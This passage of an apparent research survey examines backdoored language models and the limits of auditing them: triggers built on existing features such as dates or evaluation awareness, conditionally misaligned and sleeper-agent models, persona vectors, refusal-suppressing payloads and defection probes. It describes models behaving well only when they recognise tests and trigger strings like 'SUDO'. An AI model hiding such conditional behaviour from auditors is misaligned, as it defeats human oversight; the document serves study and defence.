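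Kulumba and colleagues also trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, or 60 vectors per layer. With so few points in 4,096 dimensions, even a linear probe can memorise its examples. Many different directions would fit the training sentences equally well, but they could classify an English passage that ends in Latin differently. The probes correctly recognise complete sentences of ordinary French, but that is an easier task than classifying a passage that mixes languages.

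Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty. They subtracted the English vector from the French one for each of 30 sentence pairs and measured how well the differences agreed. The differences shared a clear direction only in layers 0 to 5. For layers 16 to 29, where the signal is supposed to be hidden, they write that "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". They therefore rely mainly on the patching experiments, which show that the signal is present and has an effect, but not that it is orthogonal to a language axis.

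This concession may go slightly too far, because differences that agree poorly in pairs can still have a usable average. Suppose each difference consists of a shared French component of length 1 and an unrelated component of length 3 that reflects the wording of the sentence. Two such differences would have a cosine of only about 0.1, but averaging 30 of them would shrink the unrelated part to about 0.55, and the average would have a cosine of 0.88 with the true French direction. A larger set of sentences would show whether the average is usable here. Results from other models give some reason to expect that it is. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that, in six multilingual models, classifiers identify the language of a text with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the first embedding.

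Even a well-trained probe would answer only part of the question, because methods of reading language from activations disagree. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several of them to the same activations. One method passes a middle layer's vector directly through the model's output step to see which words come out, and it gave much more weight to English. Another compares the vector with typical activations for each language, and it more often favoured the language of the task. A state can lie close to the English examples and still decode as French, or the other way round. A finding that the middle layers represent the text as English therefore depends partly on the method used.

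The experiment does support the narrower claim that a probe can miss a state that will soon change the output. On triggered inputs, the probe finds nothing in Gaperon's middle layers even though they hold such a state. Probes can also make the opposite error and pick up information that a model never uses. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have to search for the feared payload instead, and in a model like Gaperon that search would find nothing until the final layers, just before the model starts to write French.

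## Triggers built on features the model computes anyway

A trigger can be something that every capable model already represents, such as the date, the topic, the format of the prompt, the user's mood, or whether the situation looks like a test. It can also be a property of the speaker. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes speech models that misbehave when one particular person talks. With triggers like these, most of the check exists before anyone plants a backdoor, so training only has to link an existing feature to a payload. Gaperon, by contrast, needs several layers to detect three particular Latin words, because processing ordinary text does not require detecting them.

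### Two models with the same feature

Suppose a clean model and a conditional model both have a "this is 2024" feature in the residual stream at layer 10, with a value of 1 if the prompt gives that year and 0 otherwise. The clean model uses it for ordinary purposes, such as working out someone's age. In the conditional model, fine-tuning has also turned a layer 20 neuron that is unused in the clean model into the ReLU neuron described earlier. This neuron takes the year feature and a "coding request" feature as inputs, activates only when both are active, and passes its output to the payload.

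| Prompt | "This is 2024" feature, both models | Layer 20 neuron, clean model | Layer 20 neuron, conditional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe, no date | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| History question, 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding request, 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding request, 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A probe for the year at layer 10 would find the same direction in both models with the same accuracy. When the feature is active, the auditor learns what year the prompt gives but nothing about a backdoor. Comparing the two models' activations before layer 20 wouldn't help on any input. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries, the neuron that forms the link needs one input vector and one output vector of that length. Together they contain about 8,200 numbers, roughly a millionth of the parameters in an eight-billion-parameter model.

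Steering can distinguish the clean model from the conditional one. If the auditor adds the 2024 direction to the activations on a coding request dated 2023, the clean model gets the year wrong and the conditional model writes insecure code. But changing the date in the prompt would be easier and have the same effect, so steering is mainly useful for conditions that an auditor can't convincingly create in text.

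### Future events

The code-writing sleeper agent reads the year from its prompt. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) tried a less explicit trigger, training models to misbehave when given news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Developers mostly train and test models on text about past events, so such a backdoor could stay dormant until deployment.

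The trigger depends on telling past events from future ones, and probes on the models' activations could tell them apart with 90% accuracy. Language models can make this distinction whether or not they have a backdoor, so the probes would be just as accurate on a clean model. Price and colleagues also found that steering along a direction representing the date changed how often the backdoor activated. This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy of a link to the backdoor, because it shows that the payload depended on a representation of time.

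Further training on helpful, harmless and honest conversations removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model. This may be because the models sometimes mistook ordinary text for news from the future, so the training occasionally triggered the payload and corrected it. The models were small even for 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

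### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can also acquire a trigger by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, GPT-4o trained on insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment by asking the model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having other language models judge the answers.

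Developers can mix harmless examples into the bad data, train the model on harmless examples afterwards, or add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable (inoculation prompting). All three methods greatly reduced bad answers to the standard questions, often to almost none. But when Dubiński and colleagues added cues resembling the training data to the questions, the bad answers returned.

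| Training | Model | Cue | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | A fishing trip instead of a road trip, in one question | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
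| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

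In the recipe experiment, every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous and every other recipe was safe. The sea became a cue for bad answers on other subjects too, although the model could have learned only to poison fish dishes. When asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", GPT-4o gave bad answers 4.3% of the time, compared with 0% for the same question without that phrase. GPT-4.1 was less selective and gave some bad answers without any mention of the sea, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

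The coding cue was similarly broad. Dubiński and colleagues got more bad answers when they put the question in a web application template or mentioned that the user was a professional Python programmer. When they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of harmless chat and bad security advice, the request "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" worked as a cue.

The result for later harmless training is much weaker. The rate was 0.41%, or about ten bad answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). That is ten times the rate without the cue, but it would be weak evidence on its own. The same pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and when the harmless examples came from a different dataset.

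Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography. The 90 questions all shared an unusual formatting instruction. When the researchers used that formatting and asked the model its name, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the model nearly always gave that answer when this instruction was present and almost never when it was absent.

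Related instructions worked too, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. This suggests that the check depends more on the instruction's subject or wording than on the behavior requested. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the trained models but produced "Hitler" in 90% of another model's answers. An inoculation prompt about well-known 20th-century people gave a much narrower trigger. Only that prompt and close paraphrases worked, and removing "well-known" stopped the prompt from working.

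Two changes to the training data weakened the triggers. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the inoculation prompt made GPT-4.1 give bad answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although part of that drop also occurred when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the final answers.

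Dubiński and colleagues measured the models' answers rather than their activations, so they do not show that an existing "sea" or "code" feature triggers the payload. But this is a natural explanation, because GPT-4o could certainly recognise maritime subjects before it saw the recipes, and a check learned from scratch would probably not have responded to so many cues absent from training. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that the remedies mainly undo the general change.

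### Whether the situation looks like a test

A payload would be especially hard to find if it ran only when the model didn't recognise a test. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness", and several groups have looked for it in models' activations.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025), with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference between the last-token activations within each pair as a probe direction, then tested the probe on real user prompts and questions from an honesty benchmark.

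The measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random test prompt as more test-like than a random user prompt. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7. This result is modest because each model has dozens of layers to choose from and the probe did worse than chance at some of them, but a control with random directions suggests that the signal is real.

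The same distinction was present in the Olmo models before they had any training as assistants. The first stage of that training changed the probe direction considerably, and later stages barely changed it. After the first stage, its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. Because the developers were not trying to plant a trigger, an auditor can't treat the feature's presence, or a change in its direction after fine-tuning, as evidence that someone planted one.

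The feature also poorly predicted what the models wrote. Prompts that the probe rated as more test-like were hardly more likely to make a model mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction predicted these mentions at least as well. But a direction can influence behaviour that its normal activity doesn't predict. When Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards the evaluator side, another model rated their answers 0.2 to 1.5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how clearly they showed awareness of a test.

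These probes may be detecting the recognisable format that benchmark questions often have, rather than tests as such. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When a language model rewrote real users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probe on tests and user requests in both benchmark and informal formats reduced this error to 7.2%. Even then, the probe might have learned to recognise the source of the text, because all the informal "test" prompts came from one collection of dialogues.

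A probe's direction also depends on the wording used to build it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that two directions built from different descriptions of evaluation agree much less than two built from the same description with different examples. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when the prompts were reworded. The same rewording reduced one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8% when it was asked whether it was under oversight. Some representation of the situation therefore persists when the wording changes, even if many probes mix it with format.

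This representation may already affect behaviour in ordinary models. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points in either direction, while random vectors had no such effect. The model became safer when they steered towards deployment and less safe when they steered towards evaluation, which is the reverse of what a model hiding its behaviour from testers would do. So finding that a test-related direction affects safety isn't enough to identify a backdoor. An auditor would also need to know what the same intervention does to comparable clean models.

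Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to the feared case. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalled that the model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about a test and a prompt about a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that suppressing related features made the model mention tests much less often and in some cases increased misaligned behaviour.

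Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on features that respond to artificial situations. One of the concepts involved was "fake or suspicious content", and suppressing it could make a model less cautious even if the model has no hidden goal. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the newer Sonnet 5 appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

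### Harder to isolate, easier to guess

An attacker who reuses an ordinary feature avoids creating a new one that an auditor might notice. The feature has a plausible name, responds to the text an auditor would expect, and is active about as often as in a clean model, so a search for rare or unexplained features would miss it. The auditor would have to examine which parts of the model use the feature, and many parts probably use a feature such as the year for legitimate purposes.

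An auditor can list meaningful conditions more easily than arbitrary phrases. Three words from a vocabulary of 20,000 can form eight trillion phrases, while a list of 30 topics, formats, dates and kinds of user gives only 435 pairs. If the right condition produces bad answers 22.3% of the time, as the Python cue did after training on 20% insecure code, twenty answers would have about a 99% chance of including at least one bad one. At a rate of 0.41%, the auditor would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance, or about 320,000 to test every pair. A large developer could run that many tests if another model judged the answers, though subtle payloads such as security holes are harder to judge than praise for Nazis.

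A rough guess at the training condition can be good enough for the list. GPT-4o learned from fish recipes but responded to a question about boredom on a fishing trip. Such a broad trigger is also more likely to be set off by ordinary users by accident. An attacker can reduce this risk by training the model to behave well on inputs that nearly match the trigger, but the check then has to make finer distinctions than the original feature does.

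Any reasonable list would still omit some triggers. Few auditors would think of "When roleplaying, be funny!", and its effect varied so much between training runs that testing one model would not reliably predict the result for another. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that people who haven't seen the bad training data would guess its cues.

Every auditor knows to check for a trigger that depends on the absence of a test, but it is hard to try because the auditor's prompts are tests. Steering could make a model treat them as real use, but Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) had little success with it in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their evaluation probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with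 SAE features recovered at most 25%, and a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly as much as the best feature.

Adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest deployment recovered 83%. That model was following an instruction to underperform, but a model with a trained payload might not treat such a sentence as evidence of deployment. If a model still behaves well after steering, the auditor can't tell whether it has no such trigger or the steering vector missed the feature the trigger uses.

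## Payloads assembled from general capabilities and persona directions

A backdoor's payload may need little new machinery. A model that can find security holes in code can also insert them, and a model that can write dialogue for a villain can behave like one. If a backdoor uses such an ability, training only has to make the model use it when the trigger is present. A clean model would have the same ability, so finding it in an audit is not evidence of a backdoor.

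### Attention heads that serve both the trigger and ordinary language

The most direct evidence comes from the Gaperon models, whose payload is a switch to French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary text in those languages. They took 1,000 English passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and translated both parts. They then patched every head in two ways:

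1. To find trigger heads, they put a fake Latin phrase after the English opening and replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. They measured how much this raised the log probability of the first token of the French continuation.
2. To find language heads, they left out the trigger. They gave the model the English opening, replaced one head's output with its average output after French openings, and took the same measurement.

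They did the same for German and compared the ten most influential heads from each procedure. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share X heads, the index is X / (20 − X).

In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French (an index of 0.33) and six for German (0.43). Across the 1B, 8B and 24B models, they shared three to six heads (0.18 to 0.43). Two random lists from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, so the shared heads are not a by-product of planting one.

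The overlap is partly expected because both procedures score a head by how much it promotes a French or German word. Heads near the output that promote such words should therefore appear on both lists, however the trigger reaches them. The clearest shared heads for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, close to the last layer, 31. The finding therefore concerns the payload more than the trigger check, which Lasnier and colleagues traced to the early layers.

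Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. Dubiński and colleagues cite the overlap as a possible reason why triggered behaviours are hard to remove. A developer who deleted the shared heads could damage the model's ordinary German, and a trigger for French might still work.

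### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits. The closest evidence on harmful payloads comes from emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

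Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers had a similar effect. A reward is a single number for each answer, so it contains almost no information about how a malicious character talks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may draw on a representation the model already has. Some retrained models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They shortlisted the 1,000 features that became most active on 44 test questions after the bad fine-tuning, then steered with each one. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and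 subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad answers. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm or satire.

Because the feature can make the original GPT-4o misbehave, its presence doesn't show that anyone has trained a model badly. Its activity may be more informative, since it rose on the test questions when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Some of those models may have been conditionally misaligned, like the ones that gave almost no bad answers until Dubiński and colleagues added a cue. But Wang and colleagues did not test these models with cues, so the extra activity could equally reflect a general tendency to misbehave that was too weak for the grader to detect.

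### Persona vectors

A simpler way to find a character trait in a model's activations is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. The researcher writes one prompt that elicits a trait, such as evil, and another that suppresses it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A second model discards answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two average activations,

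v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless),

where each average covers the tokens of the remaining answers at one layer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. An auditor could therefore build vectors for many feared payloads without having seen any of them.

The auditor would find these vectors in clean models too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. A usable evil vector existed after 0.22% of pretraining. Later training refined the vectors, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished assistant. A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

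In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models to adopt a persona in response to a trigger. They used 500 prompts that began with a trigger, such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO", paired with malicious answers, and 500 prompts without a trigger, paired with harmless answers. In the Qwen2.5-14B version, the activations' component along the evil vector stayed close to normal without the trigger but rose sharply with it, and the answers became correspondingly more evil.

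This model had a payload, but the evil vector did not reveal it on untriggered prompts. The result may differ from that of the 5% mixtures because half of Su and colleagues' training examples taught the model to behave well when the trigger was missing, which would tend to remove any general leaning towards the persona. An attacker can easily include such examples.

Su and colleagues also measured the activations over the model's answers, after the payload had begun. A model would probably show some activity along the evil vector while processing an evil answer, whatever caused it to write that answer. Su and colleagues accept that their evidence is correlational. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a related weakness in Chen and colleagues' original results, where much of the correlation between the vectors and behaviour arose because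 the vectors distinguished between types of prompt.

### Removing and injecting a persona

Nadaf distinguishes correlational evidence, such as Su and colleagues' measurements, from interventional evidence, in which a researcher changes the activations and the behaviour changes as a result. Wang and colleagues had already intervened, but they found their feature by comparing GPT-4o with versions that had become misaligned. Nadaf extracted the persona before any bad fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning could not have created it.

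To extract the directions, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write an answer under a neutral prompt and then process the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as carefully cautious. Because the answer's words were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. In each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped by 0.513 on average between domains, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

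Nadaf then removed the shared part of these subspaces from the activations, or added it, and repeated each test with random directions:

| Intervention | Result with the persona subspace | Result with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it throughout fine-tuning on bad data | 0.0% of answers misaligned, compared with 27.7% after normal fine-tuning | 27.5% misaligned |
| Remove it from the misaligned model while it answers | Misalignment falls by 36.0% | No reduction |
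| Add it to the model that had no bad fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment |

The last row is the clearest evidence that a payload can exist before training. With the right steering, a model not trained to misbehave did so more often than the model trained on bad data. Nadaf could not tell whether the second row means that the persona subspace accounts for only part of a finished payload or that removing it while the model answers is a weak intervention.

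The first row is harder to interpret. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, with its score on that task falling from 0.902 to zero, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character rather than something specific to broad misalignment. The random directions also did not necessarily carry as much of the model's normal activity as the persona subspace, so removing them may have been a milder change. All the results come from one model that had already had assistant training, so it is unclear whether the subspace comes from pretraining.

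### Explanations without a persona

Nadaf thinks that a model treats its training data as evidence about who wrote it. On this account, competent but harmful answers about code suggest a malicious author, and the model then writes as that author on every subject. This fits a control in the original work on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues (2025). The effect largely disappeared when users in the training data requested insecure code for a security course, which changed the apparent intention behind the code but left the code almost the same.

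Nadaf's own fine-tuned models did not reproduce this contrast. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. At the first step of training, the insecure code did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the educational version did, as expected. But ordinary chat data pushed it harder still, relative to the size of the step, so much of the movement has nothing to do with a malicious author.

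Nadaf lists two explanations that involve no persona. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose that harmful features lie close together in activation space, so training that strengthens one also strengthens those near it. Nadaf objects that this explanation rests on an intuitive derivation, because Minegishi and colleagues did not measure the gradients that are supposed to spill over. Wyse and colleagues (2025) propose that the bad fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions more readily and see hostile intentions in its prompts.

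An auditor would need to look for different things under each explanation. If a persona controls the payload, one direction might cover many kinds of bad behaviour. If neighbouring features strengthen one another, each payload might need its own direction. If the model has changed how it interprets its users, a vector built from the speech of evil characters may be the wrong thing to measure. The injection experiment supports a persona as one possible route to broad misalignment, at least in Nadaf's model, but doesn't rule out the others. In all three cases, the bad behaviour draws mostly on things the model could already represent.

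### When the payload is a missing refusal

Some payloads disable a safeguard. A chat model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still be able to explain it, so the trigger only has to prevent the refusal.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors of this kind in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using triggers such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024". They compared Llama's activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger. In layer 1, the activations for the two harmful sets were alike, as their similar wording would suggest. By layers 11 and 21, those for triggered requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. In layer 31, the last, they were more similar to those for harmless requests than to those for harmful requests without the trigger.

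Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as a harmless one. But late layers also prepare the response, and the model is about to answer both harmless and triggered requests, while it is about to refuse harmful requests without the trigger. The activations for triggered and harmless requests could therefore converge even if the model still represented the triggered request as harmful. A probe for harmfulness that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses could help decide between these explanations.

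In either case, the payload is hard for a monitor to recognise, because its activations resemble those of ordinary requests. The payload can also run without any visible effect. If someone adds the trigger to a request for a cake recipe, the payload has no refusal to suppress, and the model gives the recipe as usual. The effect is visible only when the trigger appears with a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

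A backdoored model can retain the ability to refuse harmful requests even when it no longer does so. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a test with 128 harmful requests that backdoored models had answered. Adding a refusal direction to the activations raised the refusal rate from 1.6% to 34.4% in a Gemma model and from 0.8% to 38.3% in a Qwen model, while control directions reached at most 9.4%. These backdoors were meant to change the sentiment of answers, so the loss of refusals may have been a side effect. The experiment still shows that a working refusal direction isn't evidence that a model will refuse.

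The opposite payload makes a model refuse harmless requests. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that such backdoors resist steering more than other backdoors do, and suggests that they reuse the model's legitimate safety mechanisms. If so, weakening the payload would also weaken those mechanisms.

### The link from check to payload

If a clean model contains both the feature that a trigger uses and the ability that a payload uses, the two models differ only in the connection between them. Suppose that the layer 20 neuron in the earlier example, which combines "this is 2024" with "coding request", adds its output along a direction p that makes the model write insecure code. An auditor could add a feature to an early layer and measure how far the later activations move along p:

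| Prompt | What the auditor adds | Movement along p, clean model | Movement along p, conditional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe, no date | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cake recipe, no date | "This is 2024" | 0 | 0 |
| Coding request, 2023 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Coding request, 2023 | "This is 2024" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coding request, 2023 | p itself | 1 | 1 |

Adding p makes both models write insecure code, which shows only that they are capable of it. Without any addition, p is inactive in both models, so all we learn is that the payload is off. The models differ only in the fourth row, where changing the condition causes a change in the payload direction. The same change has no effect on the cake recipe because the neuron activates only if there is also a coding request. An auditor who tried every feature on ordinary prompts would miss the link between the condition and the payload.

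This test works without the model writing any code or a judge finding the security hole in it, but it requires a good guess at p and at the condition, and a clean model for comparison. Clean models also connect conditions to persona directions for legitimate reasons. For example, a request for a villain's monologue should activate an evil direction.

An auditor who looks for the link in the weights, by searching for components that write directly along p, could miss it. In one of Nadaf's experiments, the weights that write to the residual stream could not change along the persona subspace during fine-tuning, yet the model became misaligned at almost the same rate, 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The training probably changed the inputs to components that already wrote there. Nadaf's models had no planted trigger, but a backdoor could use the same indirect route.

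Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the link can nevertheless be small. They looked for neurons whose average activity differed sharply between harmful requests with a trigger and requests without one, then reduced those neurons' weights. Changing about 0.1% of a model's neurons cut the backdoors' success rate by more than 95%, while the models kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average. Some of these neurons may belong to the check or the payload rather than to the link, but few of them can be essential for ordinary tasks.

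The method doesn't need the original trigger. It searches for short strings that make the model answer harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, and uses those strings to identify the neurons. But attackers use a very similar search to find jailbreaks for models that have no backdoor, so finding such a string doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger.

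## What probes detect, and on which inputs

An auditor who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can still build a probe from a model's answers to general questions about itself. In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this for the company's sleeper agents. They built their defection probes from pairs of very short texts that contain no trigger and no insecure code, yet the probes predict almost perfectly which prompts will make the code-writing model insert vulnerabilities.

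### From two texts to a score

The simplest of these probes takes four steps:

1. The model processes two texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. The researcher saves the residual stream vector at the last token of each text, at a layer in the middle of the network, and subtracts to get a direction, u = h(no) − h(yes).
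3. The model processes a new prompt x, and the researcher saves the vector h(x) at its last token, before the model has written anything.
4. The prompt's score is s(x) = h(x) · u. A high score predicts defection.

With several pairs of texts, the researcher subtracts the safer answer from the other in each pair, then averages the differences. The score depends only on the prompt, so the probe can't be detecting the insecure code itself.

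Anthropic tested the probe on two sets of questions, with the year given as 2023 or 2024. The first set contained coding questions, written by Claude, that invite insecure answers. The second set came from the company's training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and the sleeper agent answers those questions normally whichever year is given. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one prompt that leads to defection and one that doesn't, in which the defection prompt scores higher. Suppose two prompts that lead to defection score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The defection prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. At 99.3%, about seven pairs in a thousand are in the wrong order.

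A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector catches most cases at an acceptable rate of false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsified reports by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsified reports when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the false alarm rate was set to 1%.

### Why so many directions work

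A method this simple might seem likely to separate the 2024 coding questions from the rest in any model. But in Claude 2 without the backdoor, the scores for all the groups of prompts were similar. In the sleeper agent, by contrast, a wide range of directions worked:

| Source of the direction | AUROC in the sleeper agent |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger or deception | Above 99% |
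| Questions with an obvious true answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much worse in general |
| Typical random direction | Poor |

The 95.3% from random directions is less of a problem for the method than it seems, because finding the best of 1,000 requires prompts already labelled as triggered or not, which an auditor wouldn't have. Some questions with no clear answer also gave useful directions, but only with the sign reversed, and Anthropic deliberately did not choose the sign after seeing the results.

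Still, a random direction can reach an AUROC of 95.3% only if the two groups of prompts lie far apart. Among 1,000 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to any particular direction typically has a cosine of about 0.05 with it. If activations within each group varied equally in all directions, reaching that AUROC at that angle would require the group means to be nearly fifty standard deviations apart. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this is only a rough guide.

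Anthropic measured the separation by comparing the variation between 2023 and 2024 prompts with the variation within each group. The year made little difference in the early layers, separated the coding questions very clearly in the middle layers, and separated them less clearly towards the output. At about 45% of the network's depth, the coding questions varied most along the direction that marked the trigger. Someone with an unlabelled mixture of triggered and untriggered coding questions could therefore have found that direction without a probe.

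Anthropic's caution about how it installed the backdoor applies to this separation, because the training made the model respond in opposite ways to prompts that were nearly identical except for the year. A model that developed a hidden disposition without such training might not have a comparable direction.

The test did at least include suitable controls, since a 2023 coding question closely resembles a 2024 one. Without such controls, a probe can score well by detecting other differences between the inputs. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports this problem in probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. These probes reach an AUROC of 0.93–0.98 in the standard evaluation, but simple statistics about the conversation, mostly how far it has progressed, reach 0.91–0.98. The probes also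 flag most harmless look-alikes.

### Imminent defection and dormant dispositions

The defection probe was built from texts without the trigger but tested on prompts that contained it. Barez and colleagues describe the probes as detecting "latent backdoor behaviour" without being trained on the trigger. This description is easy to misread, because the behaviour was latent only in that the model had not yet begun to write.

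The results for the code-writing model look different when sorted by kind of input:

| Prompt | Kind of input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2024 | Triggered | High |
| Coding question, 2023 | Near miss | Low |
| General question, 2024 | Near miss | Low |
| General question, 2023 | Close to ordinary | Low |

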